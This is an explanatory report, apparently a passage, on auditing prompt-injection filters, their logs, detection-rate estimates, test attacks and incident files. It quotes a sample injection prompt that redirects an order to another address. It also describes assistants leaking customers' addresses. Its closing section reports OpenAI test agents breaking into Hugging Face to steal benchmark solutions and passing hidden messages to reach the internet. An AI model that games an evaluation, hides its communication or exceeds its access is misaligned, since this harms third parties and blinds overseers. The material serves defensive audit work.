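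For the data that remains after redaction, LOG-04 limits who may read prompt logs and requires a record of who opens them. That record should give the time, the person and the specific data they opened. "Administrator viewed prompt log" would not be enough, because it doesn't show whether the person read one entry or all 2,000.

The company should also review permissions regularly and withdraw them when people change jobs. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* has auditors check that access records cover changes and deletions as well as reading. Its implementation guidance calls for a separate identity for each user, since an access record is of little use if six engineers share one account.

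An assessor can test this in an hour or two. The assessor first compares the list of people who can read the log with the current staff list, looking for anyone who has left or moved to another team. The assessor then picks some entries that the access record shows were opened, and asks for the approval and the reason for each opening. Finally, an authorised employee opens a harmless entry while the assessor watches, and they then check that the access record shows the opening. If it doesn't, the rest of the record is unreliable too.

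These checks matter most for encrypted prompts. If one administrator can approve a request, use the key and edit the access record, encryption protects Ana from thieves but not from that administrator. One person should approve the request and another should decrypt the text.

### When employees write the prompts

Suppose the retailer also gives its staff an AI assistant for internal work. An employee may ask it how to request sick leave for depression, or how to join a union. According to an article on Mondaq, 8.5% to 13% of employees' prompts contain sensitive data. The figures come from another company's collection of statistics, so they are at best a rough guide.

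Employees can seldom refuse monitoring freely because their employer has power over them, so consent is usually a poor legal basis for it. EU countries may also add their own rules for employee data. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say in introducing technology that can monitor staff. An assessor should ask whether the employer told its staff about the log and consulted them where the law requires it.

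The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, logs its own staff's use of an AI tool called GPT@EC. According to a notice by the EDPS (2026), the system records for audit the user, their email and IP addresses, the model, the prompt, the reply and the result of a safety scan. It encrypts the prompt, reply and scan result so that even system administrators can't read them. Billing relies on counts of the text sent and received rather than its content.

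The notice is a useful example of keeping separate data for separate purposes. It also warns staff that the supervisor may request information for security investigations and disciplinary proceedings. An employer that announces a log for security alone can't simply use it later to find out who has been complaining about a manager. The notice doesn't explain how an investigator would read a prompt that nobody can decrypt, so an assessor of a similar system should ask for a demonstration with an invented prompt.

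The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors examine a company's procedures for checking how employees use cloud AI tools, including usage logs and session monitoring. Auditors can do much of this without reading anybody's prompts, since they are examining the procedure. The access records under LOG-04 are also data about employees, and the retailer shouldn't use them to measure how hard its security staff work.

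### The security side's reply

Security staff object that minimal logs leave assessors unable to answer the most important questions. If the log records only a category and a score, Ana's prompt looks like an attack. The assessor can confirm that 0.86 exceeds 0.80 and that the filter followed its rules, but can't tell that it blocked a customer's ordinary request. The log would look the same even if half of the 2,000 blocks were mistakes.

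Without the text, Ana would also find it hard to challenge a record that treats her as an attacker, even though the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. Minimisation allows a company to keep the data its purpose requires, so a company that has to check its filter's decisions has a reasonable case for keeping some text.

Minimal logs also make investigations harder. The search that found 41 suspicious prompts in the March log would still work on a minimal log, but nobody could read the prompts to see whether they were attacks. An attacker may also spread an instruction over several messages, and the filter may block only the last. To reconstruct the attack, an investigator needs the earlier messages, which the filter allowed.

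The privacy argument is strongest here, because it is hard to argue that keeping the text of all 1,000,000 prompts is necessary when only a few may turn out to matter. HITRUST wants exact outputs in logs but also requires them to be sanitised, so standards haven't fully resolved the conflict either.

The retailer could keep categories and scores for every prompt and save encrypted text only for those with an injection score of at least 0.60, together with the earlier messages in the same session. This would have captured all 41 prompts from March as well as Ana's. Redacted copies would be enough for routine checks of the filter, and investigators could ask for approval to open the originals. However, an attack the classifier fails to recognise may score 0.20, and its text would not be saved. The retailer would have to send test attacks of its own to learn about those.

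## Whether blocked-prompt logs show that a filter works

An attack that scores 0.20 passes the retailer's filter and leaves no entry in the blocked-prompt log, so assessors disagree about what the log can prove. Some treat 2,000 blocks in a year as proof that the filter operated, and vendors encourage this reading. Prediction Guard's *Audit log implementation for AI systems*, for example, presents audit logs as material for the evidence packages that companies prepare for certification and procurement reviews. Other assessors object that the log covers only the attacks that the filter caught.

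Each entry in the log is good evidence that the filter was running at that moment and had a rule that matched the prompt. The retailer's filter blocked five or six prompts on an average day, so an assessor can reasonably conclude that it was running on most days. But the log would look the same whether the filter caught 1,500 of 1,600 attacks or 1,500 of 15,000. To find out which happened, the assessor needs evidence about the prompts that got through.

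### What one entry should contain

This is a complete entry for Ana's blocked prompt, with her personal details redacted:

| Field | Entry | Use to the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | 5f21c8 | Links the entry to the application's other logs |
| Time received | 3 June, 11:42:07 UTC | Allows comparison with ruleset releases |
| System | Support assistant, live website | Rules out a test copy |
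| Account and session | Codes a91b7 and s20e4 | Groups one customer's prompts without naming her |
| Source of the text | Customer message, website chat | Separates customers' words from retrieved documents and tool results |
| Classifier and ruleset | 4.2 and 5d03be | Identifies the rules in force |
| Status of the check | Completed in 42 milliseconds | Shows that the classifier ran |
| Category, score, threshold | Prompt injection, 0.86, 0.80 | Explains the decision |
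| Action | Blocked, not sent to the model | Rules out a prompt that the filter only flagged |
| Reply | Standard refusal | Shows what Ana saw |
| Text | "I'm [name], order [number]. My [health] cream hasn't come. Ignore the last address and send it to [address]." | Lets a reader judge the block |
| Review, stored separately | 5 June, ordinary request, wrongly blocked | Counts towards the filter's errors |

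The action a filter takes matters because some filters can label a suspicious prompt and still let it through. A log of 2,000 "detections" from a filter set to "annotate" prompts in this way might not contain any blocks. *Control 1.21*, part of a framework for financial firms that use Microsoft's AI products, recommends annotating for low-risk personal agents and blocking for customer-facing ones.

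Knowing whether a check ran matters most when the filter finds nothing, because an assessor could otherwise mistake a crashed classifier for a day without attacks. The results of Google Cloud's filter, Model Armor, have one field for whether a check ran and another for whether it found a match, according to its documentation, *Sanitize prompts and responses*.

The log also needs entries for allowed prompts, though usually without the prompt text. If the application logs each prompt before the filter runs, the assessor can check that every prompt has exactly one recorded outcome.

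### How the frameworks compare

HITRUST's logging requirement covers the exact input to the AI model, as well as the time, account, origin, output and model version. Assessors check these on a sample where possible. The requirement doesn't cover the filter's outcome, score or ruleset. A blocked prompt never reaches the model, so if the requirement is read literally, the retailer could pass with a log that omits Ana's prompt. An assessor should ask for blocked prompts as well, because HITRUST classes the requirement as a means of detecting attacks.

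Exact text is also the most contentious item on the list. GitLab reminds its developers not to log what users type or what the model generates.

The AI Controls Matrix covers this subject in two controls, the first of which, LOG-07, concerns which events a company logs. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors confirm that a document names these events, such as prompt injections and content policy violations, and that the scope includes successes as well as failures. LOG-07 is the more useful control for judging a filter because it brings allowed prompts into the log. The company should also keep a version history of the scope, with approvals, so an assessor can check whether anyone narrowed it during the year.

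LOG-09 covers what each record contains. Auditors look for the type of event, the time, the person or account, the source, and identifiers that link related records. They also sample users' interactions, including both the requests and the model's responses. Neither control expressly requires the filter's score or ruleset.

OWASP's *Input threats* comes closer to the sample entry. It suggests logging which detection signals a prompt triggered, the versions of the model and prompt template, any errors, and any filtering or blocking. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 lists detecting an adversarial attack among the events that trigger a log entry.

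AIUC-1 requires the least. Under B005.4, in the copy on myctrl.tools, a company may log flagged prompts to analyse and refine its filters, provided it meets its privacy obligations. This evidence is supplemental, so a certified company may have no such log. The typical evidence is a screenshot of the logging system showing what data it captures and how long it keeps them. A screenshot can show that an entry has the right fields, but not that the log includes every blocked prompt.

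### What two cloud filters log by default

Two large cloud providers leave much of the logging for customers to switch on. Many companies that rent their filter from a cloud provider assume that the provider keeps the necessary records.

Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers AI models, has a filter called Guardrails. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, the account's activity log records ordinary calls to a model by default, but records the filter's checks only if the customer turns on another category of logging, which AWS charges extra for. A sample entry dated 20 August 2026 shows that a guardrail intervened on an input after detecting an email address and, with high confidence, violent content. The entry identifies the guardrail and its version but does not include the text of the prompt.

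Two details in the same document could mislead an assessor. If several guardrails check one prompt, the entry doesn't show which guardrail made which finding. If only the organisation's centrally enforced guardrails apply, the entry has "ENFORCED" in place of the version number, so the assessor has to work out the version from the time of the entry and the guardrail's change history.

Prompt and reply text goes into a different log, which AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes as disabled by default. An AWS customer has to enable it separately in each region, and it doesn't record calls through some of Bedrock's connection points. Requests larger than 100 KB go into separate files, so an assessor who collects only the log entries won't have the longest prompts. The log automatically identifies the AWS user or role that called the model. For a public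 chatbot, that is probably the same application role for everyone who uses it, so the retailer would have to add its own session code in an optional field to tell sessions apart.

Google's Model Armor keeps its filter settings in templates. Google Cloud's *Configure logging* describes two logging switches for each template, one for changes to the template and one for the filter's checks. The second switch logs the prompt and response along with the filter's results, so a company that wants to keep only the results has to remove its customers' text afterwards. Project-wide settings have separate logging switches for models and tool servers, so a company may log its customers' prompts but none of its tool traffic.

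Even with logging on, an assessor may struggle to identify who wrote a blocked prompt. For prompts typed into Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace assistant, the filter's detailed findings and the employee's identity are in separate logs. Google Cloud's *Correlate Model Armor logs with Gemini Enterprise logs* explains how to join them by extracting a session token from each. An assessor could pick ten blocked prompts and ask the security team to identify the accounts behind them. If the team can identify only six, an investigator would have the same difficulty in a real attack.

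If logging began only in April, the lack of logged blocks from January to March is no evidence about the filter. Records of configuration changes may show when logging began. Customers can't disable these records on Google's Agent Platform, at least, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information*.

### Estimating how many attacks get through

An assessor can estimate the filter's detection rate, the share of attacks that it blocks, from two random samples of real prompts.

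The assessor first draws 200 of the 2,000 blocked prompts at random, and readers decide that 150 were real attacks and 50 were ordinary requests like Ana's. If the same 75% holds for all 2,000, the filter stopped about 1,500 attacks.

The assessor then draws 3,000 of the 998,000 prompts that the filter allowed, and the readers find 3 attacks. That is 1 in 1,000, which suggests that about 998 attacks got through in the year. The filter therefore faced about 2,498 attacks and stopped 1,500 of them, a detection rate of 60%.

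| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,500 | 998 | 2,498 |
| Ordinary prompts | 500 | 997,002 | 997,502 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on three prompts. Another random sample of 3,000 might easily have contained one attack or six. The 95% interval for the share of attacks among the allowed prompts runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%. If the true share were 0.29%, a sample of 3,000 would contain three or fewer attacks only 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.02%, the sample would contain three or more only 2.5% of the time. Applied to 998,000 prompts, these limits give between about 206 and 2,914 missed attacks, so the detection rate could be as low as 34% (1,500 out of 4,414) or as high as 88% (1,500 out of 1,706). This range treats the 1,500 as exact, but allowing for its sampling error would move each end by only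 a percentage point or two.

Even if the readers had found no attacks in the 3,000 prompts, the filter could still have missed about 1,000 attacks, which would make its detection rate only 60%. If 1 in 1,000 allowed prompts were an attack, the chance of drawing 3,000 without finding one would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%.

Reading more allowed prompts narrows the interval, but slowly. If the assessor drew 30,000 allowed prompts and found 30 attacks, the interval would shrink to between 51% and 69%. At ten seconds a prompt, the reading time would rise from about eight hours to 83. Reading mainly prompts that scored just below the threshold would find more attacks per hour, but the number of low-scoring attacks would remain as uncertain as before.

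Readers' mistakes can also distort the count. A reader who wrongly labels 1 ordinary prompt in 1,000 as an attack would find about three "attacks" in a sample of about 3,000 prompts that contained none. Two people should therefore read every suspected attack and settle any disagreement before the assessor does the arithmetic. They also need to see the earlier messages in the session, since the last message of an attack can look harmless alone.

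The detection rate also depends on whether the assessor counts prompts or attackers. If one persistent person sent 400 of the 1,500 blocked attacks, excluding that person would reduce the rate to 52%. A report is more useful if it gives both figures instead of only the higher one.

All of this requires the retailer to have kept the text of some allowed prompts. Besides prompts that score at least 0.60, the retailer could save a random 0.3% of allowed prompts, whatever their score, in redacted or encrypted form. That comes to about eight a day, which is much easier to justify to a privacy officer than keeping all of them. The software should decide at random whether to save each prompt as it arrives, so that nobody can later pick the harmless ones.

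### When the number of blocks changes

A rise in blocks per month, which assessors often chart first, can have several causes. AWS's *Troubleshooting and monitoring Amazon Bedrock Guardrails usage with Amazon CloudWatch* suggests that a continuing increase may mean a user is trying to access unauthorised data. A stricter ruleset can also cause a rise, as can a new product whose name resembles a banned phrase.

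Blocks sometimes rise only because traffic does. If a sale brings the retailer 150,000 prompts in November and the filter blocks 300, that is nearly twice the monthly average of 167 blocks, but the rate is still 2 per 1,000 prompts, the same as for the whole year. Comparing rates removes this effect, and reading a sample of the new blocks usually separates attacks from mistakes.

A fall in blocked prompts can look like an improvement when the filter is letting more through. In March, customers sent 54,000 prompts while the threshold was at 0.95. At its usual rate, the filter would have blocked about 108 of them, but the higher threshold let 41 of those through, so the log would have shown about 67 blocks. On a monthly chart, this might have looked like a period with fewer attacks. Blocks can also fall because attackers have given up or found wording that the filter doesn't recognise.

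An assessor can best spot a change in the rules by comparing the block rate under each ruleset. AWS publishes counts of filter checks and interventions by guardrail version, according to its *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics*. An abrupt change in the rate on the day of a release suggests that the release caused it. The version can appear as "DRAFT", and an assessor who finds live traffic under that label should ask why.

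Runs of zero are harder to interpret. The retailer averages 5.5 blocks a day, so if blocks occurred independently, one or two days a year would have none by chance. Three such days in a row would almost never happen. Real attacks come in bursts, which makes quiet days more common than this, but five days without a block in June would still need an explanation. The assessor can compare the possible causes using three kinds of evidence:

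| Possible cause | Daily test attack | Counts of prompts | Ruleset history |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks arrived | Blocked and logged | All agree | No change |
| The log stopped | Blocked, but no entry | Fewer log entries than filter checks | Possible change to logging settings |
| Traffic bypassed the filter | Gets through, if it took the same route | Fewer filter checks than prompts received | Usually no change |
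| Someone set the filter to flag only | Gets through with a flag | All agree | Changed action |
| A provider's update weakened the classifier | May get through with a low score | All agree | No change |

### Harmless attacks on the live system

The test attack in the table is a prompt that the filter should block but that would do no harm if it got through. The retailer could create a fictitious customer and order, then use software to request that order from the live assistant through a different account. If the filter and the other controls all failed, no real customer's address would leak.

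Tests need to cover the whole chain from block to alert. Under *Control 1.21*, a test attack on a customer-facing agent should be stopped and should raise an alert in a separate monitoring product. *Control 1.21 — Adversarial Input Logging*, the accompanying test manual, begins with an ordinary request to schedule a meeting and also includes harmless prompts that resemble attacks, which the filter should let through. Without these harmless prompts, a broken filter that refused everything would pass every test.

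The test must take the same route as customers' prompts. Two of the retailer's staff accounts skip the filter, so an attack sent from either would get through even if the filter worked. The retailer should use an ordinary customer account and record that account's code, so that the assessor can subtract the tests from the totals. If the tests were left in, one an hour would add 8,760 blocks to the year's 2,000.

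A missing log entry may only be late. According to the manual, Microsoft doesn't guarantee when audit records will appear, although 60 to 90 minutes is typical for its core services. The manual sets the waiting period at one and a half times the time within which 99% of recent records arrived. If that time was 80 minutes, the tester would wait two hours before reporting a failure.

Evidence for the months before the assessor arrives has to come from tests the retailer ran at the time. The manual schedules most of its tests monthly for customer-facing agents, quarterly for team agents and annually for personal ones. A simple daily test is easy to automate and would have settled the question about June.

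HITRUST's monthly monitoring requirement covers both signs of attack and the operation of the filters. It doesn't prescribe a method, so a company might try to meet it by looking at a dashboard once a month. An assessor who samples three months should ask what result the company expected, what it found, and what it did about any difference. If the filter failed the day after a monthly check, about 83,000 of the retailer's prompts could pass through before the next check.

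### Reconciling the counts

Test prompts provide little evidence about traffic that takes another route, so the assessor should also compare the number of prompts the application received with the number the filter checked.

Suppose the retailer used AWS's filter and its application received 82,000 prompts in June. The filter's metrics show 81,100 input checks and 600 throttled requests, which the filter rejected because too many arrived at once. AWS counts throttled requests separately, so the assessor has to add them to the checks. The total is 300 short of the number of prompts the application received. The two exempt staff accounts sent 220 of the missing prompts, and the retailer has to explain the other 80.

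The throttled requests are more worrying than the 80. If the filter fails open when it is too busy, the model received 600 unscreened prompts that month, and an attacker who noticed this behaviour could deliberately keep the filter busy. Prompts whose checks ended in an error may also have reached the model unscreened.

When a model streams its reply, the activity log can contain a second event with the same name as the original call. AWS warns that counting both overstates the number of calls. If the log also includes the further category, it can contain four events for one call. The filter's totals will also count a throttled prompt twice if the application sends it again. Small differences between totals therefore don't prove that prompts escaped the filter, and matching request identifiers is a better check than comparing totals.

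Log entries can also fail to be delivered. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-runtime inference using CloudWatch metrics* describes metrics for model calls and log delivery. An assessor who finds a gap in the prompt log can check whether deliveries failed on those days before suspecting that someone deleted entries.

### Measuring performance with test attacks

A company can measure the detection rate far more precisely by testing the filter with its own attacks. If the retailer's testers send 300 varied attacks and the filter blocks 270, the rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 86% to 93%. The test gives this narrower range with a tenth as many prompts as the sample of allowed traffic, because every prompt in the test is an attack.

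The narrow interval applies only to attacks like those in the test. The retailer would learn little about attacks in Spanish from a test of mostly English prompts. Testers who try hard to defeat the filter will record a lower rate than real customers would produce. A vendor that tuned its classifier on a public set of attacks will record a higher rate if it tests on the same set. The assessor should read a sample of the test prompts and ask who chose them.

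AIS-09, the input validation control in the AI Controls Matrix, relies heavily on adversarial testing. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check that the tests suit the company's own application and cover current and emerging attacks. Auditors also confirm that the company tracks the filter's effectiveness with clearly defined metrics and regularly updates them. The control sets no minimum detection rate, so the company has to choose one and defend it. An auditor can test the follow-up by taking one attack that got through, finding the ruleset change meant to stop it, and having someone send the attack again.

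AIUC-1 also gives testing more weight than logs. An unofficial summary, AIUC-1's *Security*, lists quarterly adversarial testing by a third party under requirement B001. The company's own measurement of its filter falls under B005.5, which is supplemental. Typical evidence for B005.5 is a report or dashboard showing false positives (ordinary prompts blocked), false negatives (attacks allowed), accuracy and speed, with dated reasons for any threshold changes.

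An assessor should ask where the number of false negatives came from, because nobody can calculate it from blocked prompts alone. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is close to useless here because so few prompts are attacks. The retailer's filter was right about 99.85% of the time, but a filter that never blocked anything would be right 99.75% of the time.

Vendors' error rates are also hard to interpret because attacks are rare. Suppose a vendor advertises a filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks only 1% of ordinary prompts. On the retailer's traffic, it would stop about 2,373 of the 2,498 attacks, far more than the present filter stops. It would also block about 9,975 ordinary prompts, so four out of five blocks would be mistakes. The present filter wrongly blocks about 1 ordinary prompt in 2,000. Whether the new filter is better depends on how much harm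 a missed attack could do, which published error rates don't measure.

OWASP notes that the same input to an AI system can produce different outputs. A filter that uses a generative model might therefore block a prompt on one attempt and allow it on another, so testers should send each prompt several times and report how often it got through.

### When tests and logs disagree

Test results should count for more than logs in judging how well a filter recognises attacks, especially rare and serious ones. A year may pass without anyone trying to extract the whole order database, and a log with no such attempts would not show that the filter could stop one. Tests are also the only evidence available for a new ruleset before its release.

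Assessors should give logs more weight than tests when judging what happened to customers. A January test can't show that the filter was running in March or that all traffic went through it. Real prompts also give a better measure of wrongful blocks, because testers rarely think of the odd ways people ask about a missing eczema cream. If testers recorded no wrongful blocks but the log contains hundreds, the assessor should rely on the log.

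The test and the samples of real prompts can also give different estimates of the same rate. The test put the retailer's detection rate at 90%, while the samples put it near 60%, with intervals that barely overlap. Chance could explain part of the difference, but more likely customers' attacks differ from the testers' attacks, or the filter changed between the two measurements. Since the samples contained only three missed attacks, the retailer can examine each one. If the current filter still lets them through, the testers should write more attacks like them and measure the rate again.

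## What an incident file must contain and whether the files are complete

When an attack gets past the filter and does damage, the retailer should open an incident file. The retailer gave the assessor six files for the year. The assessor has to find out whether each file explains its incident and whether there should have been more than six.

The assessor's earlier search found 41 suspicious prompts that the filter allowed in March. Suppose staff read them on 18 January and discover that one made the assistant reveal another customer's address, a disclosure not recorded in any of the six incident files. The prompt was sent at 14:00 on 15 March and had an injection score of 0.88.

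### Incidents and near misses

An AI security incident is an event, such as a data leak or an unauthorised refund, in which an attack, misuse or a failed protection causes harm through an AI system. A near miss is an event that could have caused such harm but didn't, either because a control stopped it or by luck. The 15 March event would have been a near miss if the database had rejected the assistant's query.

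Organisations define "incident" differently. The Cloud Security Alliance tells companies that build AI applications to keep incident records of security events "including prompt injection attempts". Read literally, this would give the retailer about 1,500 incidents from blocked attacks alone. A lawyer may prefer to count only events that the company must report, since contracts often set deadlines for handling incidents. A security team whose bonus depends on a low incident count also has an incentive to define the term narrowly, but with less justification.

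The retailer should define an incident before one happens, so that the assessor can apply that definition to real events. Under SEF-09, the incident records control in the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, auditors check that policies state when staff must record an incident. A workable rule for near misses would be to open a short file whenever an attack gets past at least one control.

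Blocked attacks deserve some attention even when they have no incident file. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests in an evidence table that auditors investigate near misses in which the company detected and blocked an attack. The auditors would use the system's logs to study what the attacker did and how well the controls worked.

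Companies can compare their incidents only if they classify them alike. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, its 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, proposes a minimum classification for incidents and near misses:

- the source of the failure, such as the model, data, configuration, access, a third party or malicious use
- the type of failure, such as a control failure or an unauthorised action
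- the consequence, including "avoided harm"
- how someone detected the event, and how long that took
- the affected configuration and the providers it depends on
- the control that prevented or limited the loss
- the correction, and the result of reassessing the system

The same form works for near misses, which makes it harder for a company to leave them out. But an event can have several sources of failure (the retailer's leak had two), and a form that has room for only one would hide the others.

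### The contents of a good file

This is a summary of the file the retailer should now open. It covers a second leak, on 2 July, which staff found by searching the database's log.

| Part of the file | Entry | How the assessor can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 18 January, 15:05 UTC, by staff reading old prompts, 309 days after the first leak | Look for earlier alerts or complaints |
| Timeline | Leaks on 15 March and 2 July, containment on 18 January | Compare with the database and release logs |
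| Versions | Model, system prompt, classifier and ruleset at each leak | Look them up in the version histories |
| Prompts and tool calls | Both conversations, with the database queries and results | Compare with the protected logs |
| People and data affected | Two customers' names and addresses | Repeat the database search |
| Cause | The permission check ignored searches by postcode. In March, the filter's threshold was also too high | Ask whether the correction deals with both |
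| Containment | Postcode search switched off on 18 January, 17:10 UTC | Find the change in the deployment record |
| Notifications | Data protection regulator on 20 January, both customers on 21 January | Read the receipt and messages |
| Correction | From 22 January, the system checks who owns every order before returning it | Read the difference between versions |
| Proof | On 23 January, both attacks, rebuilt with fictitious customers, failed in 40 attempts. All 50 ordinary postcode searches worked | Watch someone repeat the test |

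The cause is the easiest part of an incident file to get wrong. The gap in the permission check made both leaks possible, and it stayed open until January. Staff could have blamed the raised threshold instead, noted that it returned to 0.80 on 29 March, and closed the file. But the July attack scored only 0.31, so the filter would have allowed it at either threshold. When a file gives a single cause, an assessor should ask whether fixing it would have prevented the event.

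An incident file should preserve enough records for someone else to repeat the investigation. AIUC recommends keeping inputs and outputs, retrieved content, tool calls with their parameters and results, the permissions used, and any human approvals or overrides. Staff need to copy these records into the file early. Gomez and colleagues give a sample audit finding in which routine deletion removed key data before the investigation.

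A file should also keep its earlier versions. If the retailer first reported one affected customer and later two, the assessor needs to see when the number changed and on what evidence.

### What HITRUST and the AI Controls Matrix require

HITRUST requires an organisation's incident detection and response to cover threats specific to AI, such as poisoning (corrupting a model's training data) and evasion (wording an input so that a model misjudges it). The requirement has five elements:

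1. The organisation updates its incident plans or playbooks for these threats.
2. It considers them in tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an invented incident.
3. It records the specifics of AI security incidents that have occurred.
4. It feeds logs from its AI systems into its security monitoring.
5. It feeds alerts from those systems into the same monitoring.

The requirement doesn't define "specifics", so a one-page summary might pass. Its example test for implementation largely repeats the requirement, so the assessor has to devise a real one. The harmless attacks used to test the filter can also test the last two elements, if someone checks that the alert reaches the security team's screen.

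The SEF controls in the AI Controls Matrix are more detailed. The first four cover the incident policy, timely handling, the response plan and exercises. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check that exercise scenarios include unexpected AI behaviour and the compromise of a third party, and that staff act on what they learn. SEF-10 requires current contact details for regulators and the police.

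SEF-05 to SEF-09 produce most of the evidence about actual events. SEF-05 covers metrics such as the time to detect an incident and the share of incidents the company detected itself. SEF-06 covers triage, the initial sorting of events by urgency, and SEF-07 covers the response. SEF-08 covers breach notices, and the Cloud Security Alliance also recommends a chronological log of the breach's discovery, containment and impact for them.

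Under its guidance for SEF-09, each incident record should contain most of the parts in the retailer's table, plus a unique identifier, a severity rating, the date of closure and lessons learned. Application providers should add the model version, the user's session and the parameters of calls to the system. Companies should store the records apart from operational data and review them regularly for patterns.

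Auditors following SEF-09 also check whether the company verified that its corrections worked. In the matching test from Gomez and colleagues, auditors verify that incidents led to appropriate responses, such as a model update, a stronger control or a revised policy. The SEF-09 check is stricter because a company can release an update promptly without fixing the vulnerability.

### Looking for missing files

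An assessor can't tell from the six files whether a seventh is missing, so they have to start from records that other people created for other reasons. The Cloud Security Alliance treats a rise in user complaints as a possible sign of a deeper problem with the model, and help-desk staff usually hear those complaints first.

The assessor collects the year's items from each source, decides which meet the retailer's definition of an incident, and looks for a matching file:

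| Source | Items read | Incidents among them | Incidents with a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity alerts | 31 | 5 | 5 |
| Help-desk tickets found by a text search | 120 | 3 | 2 |
| Privacy complaints | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Notices from providers | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Emergency ruleset changes | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The columns don't add up to the number of incidents because one event can appear in several sources. For example, both emergency changes were responses to incidents that had raised alerts.

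The help-desk ticket without an incident file is from 3 July. A customer wrote, "your chat just gave me someone else's address", and an agent apologised and closed the ticket. This was the second leak, and the retailer could have known about it six months before opening a file. The ticket search needs phrases customers use, such as "someone else's" and "wrong name", because they don't write "prompt injection".

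In October, the model provider warned of unauthorised access to some customers' usage logs. The notice went to the purchasing department, and nobody checked whether those logs included the retailer's prompts. The retailer should have had eight files, including one covering both leaks and one for the provider's breach.

The assessor should also read the other 26 high-severity alerts, because staff may have closed a real incident as a false alarm. The assessor should ask for any files that staff merged, deleted or downgraded, and for any files about that year's events that were opened after the year ended.

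The retailer's own alerts detected 5 of the 6 incidents that have files, or 83%. Including the three incidents with missing files (the March and July leaks and the provider's breach) lowers the detection rate to 5 of 9, or 56%.

The overlap between two sources can also give a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. Alerts revealed 5 incidents and customers reported 4, with 2 in common, for a total of 7. Alerts therefore caught half of the incidents that customers reported. If they caught half of all incidents, there were about 10, and both sources missed about 3. This assumes that incidents customers notice are no more likely than others to raise an alert. In practice, conspicuous incidents tend to lead to both alerts and customer reports, so the true total is probably higher. The estimate is also very rough because the numbers are so small.

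### What an empty register means

Some companies have no incident files. Managers tend to present an empty register as proof of good controls, while sceptical assessors take it as a sign that nobody is looking for incidents.

An assessor can't tell from an empty incident register whether a company has few incidents or detects few of them. Suppose a well-protected company suffers one incident every five years on average and detects 80% of its incidents. If incidents occur independently, its register would be empty in about 85% of years. A badly protected company that suffers three incidents a year on average and detects only 10% of them would still have an empty register in about 74% of years.

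To tell whether an empty incident register means that no incidents occurred or that the company missed them, the assessor can arrange a harmless attack on the live system without warning the people who watch for alerts, then see whether anyone opens a file. A company with no recorded incidents but twelve well-investigated near misses has also shown that somebody is watching. A company with no recorded incidents or near misses should receive no credit for the empty register until it has passed a detection test.

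Assessors should judge a large number of incident files fairly. If they punish companies for every incident, staff will learn to call incidents something else.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies published accounts, so outsiders can see which records made it possible to reconstruct the event.

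OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the benchmark by stealing its solutions.

The warning signs began in May. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a chronology based on a talk by OpenAI. Agents found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal service for distributing software, and by 26 May they were using the service to reach the internet. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team noticed. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service. OpenAI revoked the stolen credentials, deleted the messages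 and fixed the flaw, but the agents later found another flaw.

Near misses like these should have their own incident files. OpenAI conceded in its August report that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Deleting the messages was a reasonable way to stop the agents from using them, but an investigator would want a copy first. Some record evidently survived, because OpenAI could still describe the messages in August.

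Hugging Face detected the intrusion when software that uses a language model to sort security signals linked several of them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to some internal datasets and credentials, listed corrections, and said the company had informed law enforcement. It also said the company didn't know which model was behind the attack and was still assessing the effect on customers.

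The most useful record came from the attacker's side. Shivam explains in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* that the agents had run their commands from a publicly accessible coding environment belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Logs from that environment let Hugging Face recover about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and match them with its own logs. A more careful attacker would probably have left no such logs, and Hugging Face would have had to rely on its own.

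The details of each action also mattered. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira told Fortune (2026) that every destructive cloud command included a setting that made it a simulation. A log of command names alone would have suggested an attempt to destroy systems. Most of the actions failed, so a log that recorded only successes would not have shown how the agents got in.

Other gaps slowed the investigation. OpenAI didn't by default monitor the system that ran its evaluations, according to Reuters reporting relayed in The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. Its employees found clues in internal logs only on 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had published its disclosure. Hugging Face had a record of the actions but didn't know who was behind them, and OpenAI didn't know who the victim was. Willison recounts that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging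 Face to revoke some credentials and was told they had already been revoked because of the attack. An incident file should therefore list every affected credential and when staff revoked it, since another company may hold the records needed to complete the account.

When Hugging Face sent the attack logs to commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. The providers' blocked-prompt logs may well have recorded Hugging Face's investigators as attackers, even though Hugging Face was the victim.

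Hugging Face later concluded that the only customer content the agents accessed was challenge solutions in five datasets. Such findings depend on which logs investigators reviewed. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that finding no bulk extraction in those logs doesn't prove that nothing left the environment.

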